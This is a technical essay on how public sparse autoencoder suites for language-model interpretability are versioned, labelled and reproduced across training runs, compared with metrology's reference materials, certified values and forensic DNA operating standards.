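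Two papers can name the same suite, layer and width without using the same latents. *HalluSAE* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by language models, uses Gemma Scope's 131k SAEs at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 values between 25 and 42. At layer 20, the only listed SAE in that range has an L0 of 34, while the symbolic-matching study uses the SAE with an L0 of 114. The same latent number therefore refers to different latents in the two papers, although both could accurately describe their SAE as "Gemma Scope, layer 20, width 131k".

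### Looking again at the same latents

When two groups use the same SAE file, the second can check the first's work without training anything. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the published labels for Gemma Scope 2 still hold when text changes language, script or wording. It uses public models, SAEs and labels in order to audit the tools that people actually use. It covers every layer of Gemma 3 27B, repeats the main analyses on two smaller Gemma models, and then moves to Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. Because the SAEs and labels were already public, a poor result could not come from the study's own training or labelling, and it would apply to labels that other researchers are already reading.

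Their choice of SAE limits this a little. The main analysis uses SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20, which is sparser than Google recommends. But when they varied both width and L0 on the 27B model, their decomposition of the effects held up.

Some SAEs have also been measured independently. Neuronpedia shows results from SAEBench, a collection of standard tests, for a layer-9 SAE of Gemma 2 9B whose folder name gives an L0 of 100. SAEBench measured an L0 of 105.3 on text from the Pile. The same page reports that splicing the SAE into the model raised the model's loss from 2.80 to 2.83. For the layer-12 SAE of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, the loss rose from 2.94 to 3.05. Because these tests use public text, outsiders can reproduce the figures.

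Individual users also re-examine single latents. In the SAE from the worked example, Neuronpedia's automatic process used GPT-4o mini to label latent 35931 "scientific terms and measurements related to chemical compounds". A user later generated a second label with GPT-5 mini, which described the latent as responding to specialist jargon in general. A third label, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is the string of phrases "health of, poor fibers, balance between". The page also lists the latent as active on 16.6% of tokens, which is far too many for a latent about chemistry and probably too many for one about jargon.

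Latent 125063 in the same SAE has conflicting labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini connects it with manufacturing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gives "code, math, or coordinate notation". The latent is active on only 0.002% of tokens, which would be about 60 tokens in the site's sample, so neither model had many examples to work from. The two models were also prompted differently. Relabelling doesn't always produce a conflict, though. Three labels for latent 12414 in the narrower 16k SAE all mention parameters.

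None of these comparisons would be possible if each user had trained a separate SAE. Because users share the same identifier for each latent, someone who doubts a label can collect more passages for that exact latent and publish a correction where the next reader will see it.

### Files that changed after release

The address is reliable only if the file behind it stays the same, and this hasn't always been true. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* originally had folders named "canonical" beside the ones named by L0. In an early version of the repository's card, Google told users to load the "canonical" SAE but didn't define the term. Google deleted these folders layer by layer in autumn 2024. The name still works in the library, which has its own list, but any code that pointed directly to a deleted folder would have stopped working.

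A later clean-up removed some SAEs from the repository. Around the start of 2025, Aric proposed in *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5* that some of the 9B residual-stream SAEs be deleted because of their learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Lieberum and colleagues had reported a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ for every run, so the deletion made the repository match their paper. Aric wrote that the extra SAEs "were not meant to be released in the first place" and expected little effect on users. Another contributor worried that some people were already using them and would get confusing errors. Google merged the change, which affected six of the seven widths at layer 20.

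References to older files remain elsewhere. For example, Neuronpedia has a page for a layer-20 SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 54, but the cleaned-up folder doesn't contain it. The closest SAE there has an L0 of 53, and a user could easily mistake it for the same file with the L0 rounded differently.

EleutherAI planned a different kind of change for its Llama 3 8B set, which was to update the unfinished SAEs as training continued. The folder name would stay the same while the weights changed, so code written for the earlier file would run without an error but give different results.

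A commit hash, a short code that identifies the exact contents of a repository at one moment, would fix these problems. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions, so a paper that gives the hash and the full folder name lets readers retrieve the same weights even if the publisher has since deleted or replaced them. This is why the contributor who worried about the removed Gemma Scope SAEs suggested adding the hash to the error message. For a canonical SAE, readers also need the version of the library's list, unless the paper states the L0. Readers can't retrieve the weights this way if the publisher takes down the whole repository.

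### Changes that a commit hash would miss

Identical weights can still behave differently after loading. Llama Scope's SAEs need a rescaling of the activations and a fixed threshold, but *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) reports that version 6.44.2 of the loading library applied neither automatically. The paper adds both steps in its own code. It rescales the activations to an expected length of √d, where d is the number of values in an activation (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, giving a length of 64), and then applies a threshold of 0.3555. It excludes the start-of-text token when computing the scaling statistics, because that token's activation is abnormally large. Another group that loaded the same file, with the same hash, but skipped these steps would see a different set of active latents.

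Numerical precision can have a smaller effect of the same kind. The symbolic-matching study ran Gemma in a 16-bit format, while *HalluSAE* ran Gemma in a 32-bit format and the SAE in a 16-bit one. If a latent's strength is very close to its threshold, rounding can switch it on in one setup and off in the other.

The configuration entries on the website should help with loading, but some are missing. The pages for one of Llama Scope's layer-1 SAEs and one Gemma Scope 2 SAE show "No Configuration Found", even though the Gemma Scope 2 SAE has a file path. Complete entries can also be misleading, since the Gemma Scope ones list the Pile under "Dataset" but Google trained the SAEs on different text.

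Labels are stored on the website, separately from the weights, so a hash for the SAE doesn't identify them. A paper that relies on a label needs to quote it and give the date, the labelling model and the prompting method. Some latents, such as latent 20420 in the worked example's SAE, have no label. That latent also has no known activations, but its direction strongly promotes words for "project" in Ukrainian, Russian, Polish and other languages. It may respond to text that is rare in the mostly English sample.

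Publishers can also finish the weights long before the labels. The demo page for the suite by McDougall and colleagues gave 26 January 2026 as the expected date for complete labels. On 28 January, Chanin and colleagues were still uploading some of them and had moved the estimate to 14 February. They already offered pages for more than 64 million Gemma 3 latents, but a latent may have lacked a label only because it hadn't been added yet.

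Hosted services can disappear. McGrath and colleagues offered a map of the latents in Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B SAE, and a tool called AutoSteer that picked latents for a requested behaviour and set their strengths. Goodfire deprecated its SAE demo interface and API in February 2026. The company had already released the SAE's weights, so other groups can still steer the model with latents they choose themselves. To repeat an experiment that used AutoSteer, they would need a record of which latents it picked and the strength it set for each.

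## What do reference materials and operating standards each do in a laboratory?

A fixed file and a complete address let two groups examine the same SAE. Laboratories in other sciences also share objects to compare results, and metrologists, who study measurement, have specified the properties such an object must have before anyone relies on it. Their definitions offer a way to judge what public SAE suites can do.

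### What counts as a reference material

A reference material is "sufficiently homogeneous and stable with respect to one or more specified properties", and someone must have shown that it suits its intended use. A certified reference material is a reference material with at least one certified value. These current definitions appear in *SRM Definitions*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which makes and sells such materials. They follow *Reference materials*, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in June 2026. It replaced a 2015 guide and revised the definitions of "certified reference material" and "certified value".

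A reference material doesn't need an assigned value. JCGM's *reference material*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, gives the example of human serum with no assigned cholesterol value. A laboratory can measure this serum every week to see how much its results vary, but can't use it to check whether they are right. The property doesn't have to be a quantity either, as in the entry's examples of colour charts and DNA with a specified sequence.

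NIST calls most of its certified materials Standard Reference Materials (SRMs). Each SRM has at least one certified value that is traceable to an internationally recognized reference system, such as the SI units. NIST considers certified values suitable for calibrating or checking a measurement procedure. It certifies a value only after investigating or accounting for every known or suspected source of bias.

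### What a certified value requires

*Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments of the NIST* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020) lists six conditions for a reference material's value. The value must describe a specified property, apply to any sample above a minimum size, and stay the same for a stated period. It must also be accurate within a stated interval, traceable, and documented well enough for users to rely on it. Each condition is a matter of degree, and NIST staff judge how much is enough for the intended purpose.

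The property has to be specified carefully. "Concentration of chromium in water" doesn't specify which form of chromium, what kind of water or which method. For some properties, the method is part of the definition. A metal's Rockwell hardness, for example, is defined as the result of the Rockwell test. NIST has to refer users to the procedure behind such a value. It doesn't have to do this for other values, because any valid method should give the same result.

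A reference material is homogeneous if the property is uniform throughout it, but whether it is uniform enough depends on the sample size. A sediment prepared for chromium tests on 500 mg samples may be too uneven for a method that uses 5 mg, since a few chromium-rich grains could dominate such a small sample.

Stability means that the value stays within stated limits for a stated time under stated storage conditions. NIST continues to measure its materials after release. Beauchamp and colleagues present 19 years of results for an oyster tissue reference material. Four aluminium measurements and one cobalt measurement disagreed with the certified values. The disagreements were erratic over time, and chemically similar elements didn't shift together, so the likely cause was measurement error rather than a change in the tissue. When NIST has serious doubts about a certified value, it stops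 selling the material until new measurements resolve them.

The uncertainty is usually an interval that should contain the true value with 95% confidence. If $u$ is the standard uncertainty, which is comparable to a standard deviation, the interval is roughly the value plus or minus $2u$. Metrologists call $2u$ the expanded uncertainty and the multiplier, here 2, the coverage factor $k$.

A result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each link adding some uncertainty. People sometimes confuse traceability with what Beauchamp and colleagues call "trackability", a record of who has held a material and how they stored it. Such a record can show that two laboratories received the same material, but it isn't evidence that the assigned value is correct.

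A reference material's certificate lists its intended purpose, its certified values and their uncertainties, the methods used to determine them, instructions for storage and use, and usually an expiry date.

### When a good material still misleads

A material can meet all six conditions and still behave differently from the samples a laboratory normally tests. *Understanding and Implementing Commutability* (Miller, 2019) calls a material commutable if, across different measuring systems, a given amount of a substance produces the same response in the material as in patients' samples.

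Suppose two hospital methods agree on blood from every patient. On a processed blood product, method A reads 5.0 and method B reads 4.0, because a preservative interferes with B. If the hospital raises all of B's results by 25% to match A on this product, B will read 25% too high for patients. IUPAC's definition of *commutability of a reference material* compares the relation between two procedures' results on the reference material with the relation between their results on other samples, usually routine ones. In the example, the ratio of B to A is 0.8 for the product and 1 for patients, so the product isn't commutable for these two methods.

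A reference material that isn't commutable for one pair of methods might still be commutable for another. Beauchamp and colleagues criticize the standard definitions for treating commutability as a property of the material alone, when it also depends on the methods. A material shown to work with five methods may therefore not work with a sixth.

### Materials without certified values

NIST also issues lower grades of material. One, confusingly called a "Reference Material" (RM), has only non-certified values, which are NIST's best estimates but don't meet its criteria for certification. Another, the Research Grade Test Material, is at an earlier stage. NIST has prepared it to be homogeneous and stable, but usually hasn't measured every property that users might care about.

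The six conditions determine what NIST will publish. If NIST doubts that the property is well specified, or that the material is homogeneous or stable, it publishes no value. If those three conditions are met but accuracy, traceability or documentation falls short, it can publish a non-certified value. A non-certified value needs a fuller explanation than a certified one, because users have to know how NIST obtained it and what its stated uncertainty leaves out.

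These lower grades are still useful. Beauchamp and colleagues distinguish standardization, which adjusts procedures so that they give true values, from harmonization, which brings procedures into agreement even if nobody knows the true value. NIST intends SRMs for standardization and RMs for harmonization. Ten laboratories could use an RM to bring their results into close agreement and still all be wrong by the same amount.

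### Checking a method for bias

Goes (2023), in *Interpretation of measurement results on CETEM certified reference materials*, works through a check on a certified sample of bauxite, the main ore of aluminium. The certified property is "available alumina", the share of the ore that dissolves as alumina in a hot caustic solution. The certificate gives 59.33% with an expanded uncertainty of 0.53%. The coverage factor is $k = 2$, so the standard uncertainty is half that, 0.265%.

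The laboratory measures the sample on six days and gets 60.10, 59.40, 59.60, 59.44, 59.80 and 59.35%. The mean is 59.62% and the standard deviation is 0.289%. Dividing by $\sqrt{6}$ gives a standard uncertainty of 0.118% for the mean. The remaining steps compare the difference from the certified value with the combined uncertainty:

$$\Delta = |59.62 - 59.33| = 0.29$$

$$u_\Delta = \sqrt{0.118^2 + 0.265^2} = 0.29$$

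$$U_\Delta = 2 \times 0.29 = 0.58$$

The difference of 0.29 is smaller than 0.58, so the laboratory has found no significant bias.

If the laboratory had ignored the certificate's uncertainty and treated 59.33% as exact, its limit would have been only $2 \times 0.118 = 0.24$, and it would have wrongly concluded that its method was biased. That uncertainty would also keep the limit at about 0.53 even if the laboratory measured the sample thousands of times, so the check can't detect smaller biases.

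The comparison also depends on how the laboratory dissolves the ore. The example uses 143 °C, and a hotter solution can dissolve aluminium minerals that would otherwise remain solid. A laboratory that raised the temperature would measure a different quantity, so its result could differ from the certificate even if its instruments were working correctly.

### Why one material can't both calibrate and validate

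Calibration sets the relation between an instrument's reading and the quantity of interest. Validation provides evidence that the whole procedure gives good enough results. A note in ISO's *Terms and definitions used in connection with reference materials* (2008), an amendment to ISO Guide 30, rules out using one material for both calibration and validation in the same procedure. JCGM has much the same rule.

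Beauchamp and colleagues illustrate proper validation with a test for a form of vitamin D. A laboratory calibrates its instrument with dilutions of one SRM and finds that the reading equals 0.04 plus 10.00 times the concentration in nanograms per gram. It then tests a different SRM, a blood serum with a certified value of 3.06 ± 0.11. The reading is 30.6, which the calibration converts to 3.06 ± 0.24. This agreement is evidence for the method because the serum was not used in the calibration.

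Suppose the laboratory had calibrated with the serum instead, and an unrelated substance in it had raised the reading to 40.6. The laboratory would have set its scale so that 40.6 meant 3.06. Testing the serum again would give the expected 3.06, but a patient with the same vitamin level and none of the other substance would get a result of about 2.3. Remeasuring the calibration material can show only that the procedure is stable and the data analysis works.

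### A certified material inside an operating standard

An operating standard specifies who should run a test, what to do with an unclear result, and how to check and report the work. None of these reference materials covers those decisions. Forensic DNA typing has both a certified reference material and an operating standard.

Crime laboratories identify people mainly by short tandem repeats, places in the DNA where a short sequence is repeated and the number of repeats varies between people. Most people have two copies of each place, so a DNA profile is largely a list of pairs of repeat counts.

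NIST's *Standard Reference Material 2391d PCR-Based DNA Profiling Standard* (2023) is the certificate for a box of five DNA samples. At a place in the genome called TH01, sample A has repeat counts of 7 and 9.3, where ".3" means three extra bases, and sample C has 8 and 9.3. Sample D is a 3:1 mixture of A and C, so it shows 7, 8 and 9.3. NIST certifies results at 35 places on the ordinary chromosomes, plus a sex marker and further places on the X and Y chromosomes. It tested the samples with 40 commercial typing kits and several sequencing methods. The certified values are valid until 31 October 2027.

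Some numbers on the certificate are not certified values. The DNA concentration of sample A, 1.6 ± 0.5 nanograms per microlitre, is non-certified, so the box is a much weaker reference for measuring the amount of DNA than for typing it. A laboratory may also get a result that conflicts with the DNA sequence without having made a mistake. At one place in sample B, all the kits of the usual type that NIST tested give 17 repeats, although sequencing shows 18. These kits infer the count from the length of a DNA fragment, which is shorter here because four bases are missing nearby. NIST explains this in a footnote.

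The FBI's quality assurance standards govern how laboratories carry out DNA typing. US law requires compliance from every DNA laboratory that receives federal grants or participates in the national DNA database (FBI, 2025). Auditors check each laboratory against the standards and against any stricter rules of its own.

The original 1998 standards already required laboratories to check their procedures every year, and after any substantial change, against a suitable NIST material or one traceable to a NIST standard (Standard 9.5, quoted in *NIST Standard Reference Materials to Aid Human Identity Testing Applications*). Laboratories must still use a certified material, and NIST (2026) gives SRM 2391d as an example in a notice about a newer product.

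The rest of the standards cover training, procedures and checks, which a reference material can't provide. The FBI's *Quality Assurance Standards for DNA Databasing Laboratories* (2025), the version for laboratories that type samples from known people, defines an analyst as someone who has completed training, passed a competency test and entered a proficiency testing programme. Analysts follow a step-by-step written procedure and run control samples alongside the real samples, including a known DNA sample to show that the copying reaction worked and a sample with no added DNA to reveal contamination. In criminal casework, laboratories also need written procedures for their reports, and reviewers check the case files.

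The standards also require a threshold, the minimum signal height at which a laboratory can reliably distinguish a peak from background noise. Suppose one laboratory sets its threshold at 50 units and another at 150. Both could type NIST's samples correctly if all the peaks were above 1,000. On a weak crime-scene stain with a peak at 100, only the first would record a possible DNA type. The FBI's definition doesn't set a single number, so both laboratories could be complying. But each must base its threshold on validation tests, which an outside expert can examine.

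Crime-scene samples can also be much harder to interpret than the certified ones. SRM 2391d has only one mixture, with DNA from two people. NIST released RM 8043 in February 2026 to provide more realistic samples. NIST says the set includes mixtures of up to three people and two samples of degraded DNA. But the values in RM 8043 are non-certified, so it can't satisfy the FBI's requirement. Difficult samples are also hard to certify, because results from small amounts of DNA or damaged DNA vary by chance. Laboratories may therefore need both SRM 2391d to check their results against certified values and RM 8043 to practice on realistic evidence.

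American courts also consider operating standards. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that federal judges may weigh when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. They include whether anyone has tested the technique, whether experts have reviewed it, its error rate, how widely scientists accept it, and whether "standards controlling the technique's operation" exist and are maintained. As an example of such standards, the Court cited a voice identification case in which a professional organization had a standard for the technique. The Court meant the factors as a flexible guide, so a missing standard doesn't automatically exclude evidence. The standards factor concerns how people operate a technique, so a laboratory couldn't satisfy it just by owning certified DNA reference material.

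### The reference genome as a shared map

The human reference genome, another kind of shared object, is a published DNA sequence that geneticists use as a coordinate system. A laboratory can report a variant by its chromosome and position, and others can find the same place. Positions can change between versions, so a position is ambiguous without a version number. For example, the site of factor V Leiden, a variant that raises the risk of blood clots, is position 169,519,049 on chromosome 1 in version GRCh37 and 169,549,811 in its successor, GRCh38.

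The human reference genome comes from particular donors, and one anonymous man supplied about 70% of GRCh38. It wasn't designed to represent a healthy or typical person. GRCh37 contained the factor V Leiden variant, so a program that listed only differences from GRCh37 would flag most people, who lack the variant, and would list nothing at that position for someone with two copies. The coordinates still worked because users only needed to agree on where the position was.

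The FBI has forensic laboratories describe mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, by its differences from the revised Cambridge Reference Sequence. This gives analysts a common notation, but they need control samples and certified materials to check whether they read a sample correctly. Similarly, the reference genome is not certified to have normal or healthy bases, and NIST supplies separate DNA samples for checking the accuracy of genome sequencing.

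### Requirements for a shared artifact

The table turns these examples into questions that people can ask about any shared artifact, including an SAE suite.

| Requirement | Question | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinates | Can users name a location and the version it belongs to? | A shared map |
| Specified property | Is it clear what the artifact is a reference for, and by which procedure if that affects the result? | Any reference material |
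| Homogeneity | Does the property hold for every copy, and for every part above a stated size? | Any reference material |
| Stability | Does the property stay the same for a stated period, and do users hear about changes? | Any reference material |
| Fitness for use | Has someone shown that the artifact is good enough for a stated purpose? | Any reference material |
| Value and uncertainty | Is there an assigned value, with an interval that accounts for known sources of error? | A certified material |
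| Traceability | Does a documented chain of calibrations connect the value to an accepted reference? | A certified material |
| Certificate | Can users find the values, methods, intended use and period of validity in one document? | A certified material |
| Commutability | Does the artifact behave like real samples under the methods that people use? | Comparing or adjusting methods |
| Independent check | Is there another material that played no part in calibration? | Validating a method |
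| Qualified people | Who may run the technique, and how do they show competence? | An operating standard |
| Steps and controls | Is there a written procedure, with control samples that would reveal a failure? | An operating standard |
| Thresholds | Do validation tests support the cut-offs that decide a result? | An operating standard |
| Reporting and review | What must a report contain, and who checks it? | An operating standard |

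## Would a second training run find the same features?

NIST can certify the repeat counts in a DNA sample because they are properties of the sample and don't depend on who measures them. It is less clear that an SAE's latents are properties of the language model in the same way. The seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts, and a different seed may produce different latents. A published dictionary describes the model better if most of its latents would reappear in a run with another seed.

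### How to compare two dictionaries

Because a latent's index is arbitrary, researchers compare directions instead, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{d}') = \frac{\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{d}'}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{d}' \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives the average absolute value of their cosine as about 0.035 in 512 dimensions. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. This is far above chance, but two directions that just reach it are still quite different, because only about half of the squared length of one lies along the other.

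Researchers also need a rule for pairing latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose dictionaries A and B have two latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| A2 | 0.91 | −0.09 |

A1 and A2 are both closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 0.85. The algorithm therefore pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.55. Only A2's pair passes 0.7, so half of A's latents have a match. If each latent were matched to its nearest neighbour instead, both would have a match.

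The two rules rarely disagree in real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports essentially the same result with either rule. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a 98% overlap between the sets of latents that each rule matched.

A bigger difference is whether only the decoder direction has to match, or also the encoder direction, which helps determine when a latent is active. Paulo and Belrose match encoders and decoders separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pick the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7.

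### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. The similarities between paired latents fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated pairs. Paulo and Belrose call latents without a close match "orphans".

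Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would have no match. Some latents must therefore appear in nearly every run and others in almost none. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero.

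Orphans can still have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its best counterpart in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10 and a vague label about short groups of characters inside words. Latents that appeared in more runs had better-scoring labels on average, but many orphans also scored well. A single run therefore probably misses some latents that people would find easy to understand.

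Paulo and Belrose also varied the training setup. Wider SAEs agreed less across seeds, as did SAEs with more active latents per token, while longer training increased agreement. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

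Gerasimov and colleagues measured how likely each latent is to reappear in another training run. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They divided this count by 95 to get the latent's reappearance rate.

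The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were in the middle of the range. About 52% were what Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The paper also gives figures of 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting, so these shares are approximate.

To see how much each group matters, they set randomly chosen latents to zero and measured the harm to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm to both. At those average frequencies, four unstable latents are active more often than one stable latent, so rarity alone doesn't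 explain the difference.

The labels of stable and unstable latents also differ. Unstable latents more often respond to spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. In a test of 100 labels, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

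Unstable latents can still reflect real structure. If several features lie in one plane, many pairs of axes describe that plane equally well, so two runs might learn different axes that span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the directions learned for the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

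Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. The runs seem to cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. This is a much looser match than finding the same individual latents, because the region is large, with an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions in use) of about 450 to 500 out of 768. They also caution that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

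One control experiment used SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of those SAEs' latents reappeared across training runs, yet their automatic labels could still score highly. Checking whether latents reappear can therefore reveal a failure that label scores don't show.

Longer training helped only up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The activation rule also made a difference, as these results for the same layer and width show:

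| Activation rule | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs had the most consistent features across seeds but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU, the activation function used in both Gemma suites, produced about a third as many unstable latents as TopK at the same reconstruction quality. Qwen-Scope uses TopK, so seed dependence may be a larger problem there, although results on GPT-2 can't confirm this.

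### Why 30% and 0.75 don't contradict each other

A mean reappearance rate of 0.75 implies that about 75% of one run's latents should have a match in a typical second run, the same quantity that Paulo and Belrose put at 30%. The two figures differ because of how and where each group measured.

Paulo and Belrose require both the encoders and the decoders to match, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoders. This choice can greatly change the result. Jedryszek and Crook trained small SAEs on images of handwritten digits and applied both rules to the same dictionaries. In one setting, 48% of latents had a match by decoder alone, but only 1.7% did when the encoders also had to match.

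The SAEs were also very different. The 30% comes from a much larger language model, an MLP rather than the residual stream, and a dictionary eight times as wide. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement tends to be higher for smaller models and smaller SAEs. Pythia 160M allows a somewhat closer comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of a version of that model. At each of the three layers they tested, over half of the latents were stable, so at least half must have had a match in a typical pair of runs. Paulo and Belrose's figure for the model's MLP was 42%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the site or the training text, and some from the encoder requirement.

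Anyone who quotes a percentage for seed agreement therefore needs to give the matching rule, the model, the site and the width with it.

### How many runs does an estimate need?

If a latent has a true reappearance rate of $p$ and researchers look for it in $N$ independent runs, the standard error of their estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a latent with a true rate of $p = 0.75$, the standard error is about 0.04 with 95 comparisons and 0.31 with two. With only two comparisons, the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a latent with a true rate of 0.5 would appear in both runs a quarter of the time and look perfectly stable. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 at $p = 0.75$ takes 19 comparisons, or 20 runs in total.

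The average for a whole dictionary is much easier to estimate than the reliability of a single latent, because thousands of latents contribute to it. Paulo and Belrose got a useful figure of 42% from one pair of runs. But one pair gives very little evidence about how reliable any particular latent is, which is usually what someone reading a latent's page wants to know.

### Dictionaries of different widths

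Seeds are only one source of variation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether wider SAEs find the same latents as narrower ones, only in more detail. They added single latents from a wide SAE to a narrow one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the narrow SAE had missed. If it got worse, the narrow SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicated it.

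Some of the extra latents in wide SAEs represent information that narrow SAEs miss, so narrow SAEs are incomplete. Others combine things the narrow SAEs already represent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE could use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A wider one could use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, even though they contain no new information.

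To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The review version of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that the meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four of them to represent each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents, and explained 55% of the variance in their directions. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The splits are clearly meaningful, though they leave almost half of the variance unexplained.

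Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a unique and complete set of basic units. Their result also means that agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a latent is a basic unit. Two runs could both learn a "blue square" latent because they share a sparsity penalty that favours it, even though that latent combines simpler ones.

Part of this work used two Gemma Scope SAEs, one with 16,384 latents and one with 32,768. To separate new latents from redundant ones, Leask and colleagues used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. They based both values on exploratory tests, so users can't safely reuse one suite's threshold for another.

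The effect of width on seed agreement is also less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

### Can better training make runs agree?

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. Across three seeds, the share of live latents that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 stayed live, and 35% of those is roughly 600 shared latents, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller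 dictionary, but they haven't yet compared the penalized SAE with one that was small from the start.

More training data also increases the overlap between SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. At 50 million tokens, many standard quality measures were already close to the reference. Two SAEs can therefore perform about equally well even when most of their latents differ.

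One of their examples also shows that a best match may mean little. A latent labelled as medical, particularly about cancer, was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code, with an average alignment between 0.4 and 0.6.

These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be extremely unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights.

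*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes how SAEs learn by replacing the encoder's single pass with a separate search for the best feature strengths for each activation, which takes more computation. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between dictionaries was 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE methods.

They also tested whether agreement between runs is a sign of accuracy, using artificial data for which they knew the true directions. Methods that agreed more across seeds also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. But recovery depended heavily on how many directions the data contained. TopK SAEs recovered 3,072 directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but the average fell to 0.23 with 9,216 directions. Since nobody knows how many directions a real language model uses, it is hard to say which case is closer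 to Gemma or Llama.

A publisher could also combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from multiple seeds, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Publishing one SAE this way requires training several, which would take a lot of compute for a suite with hundreds.

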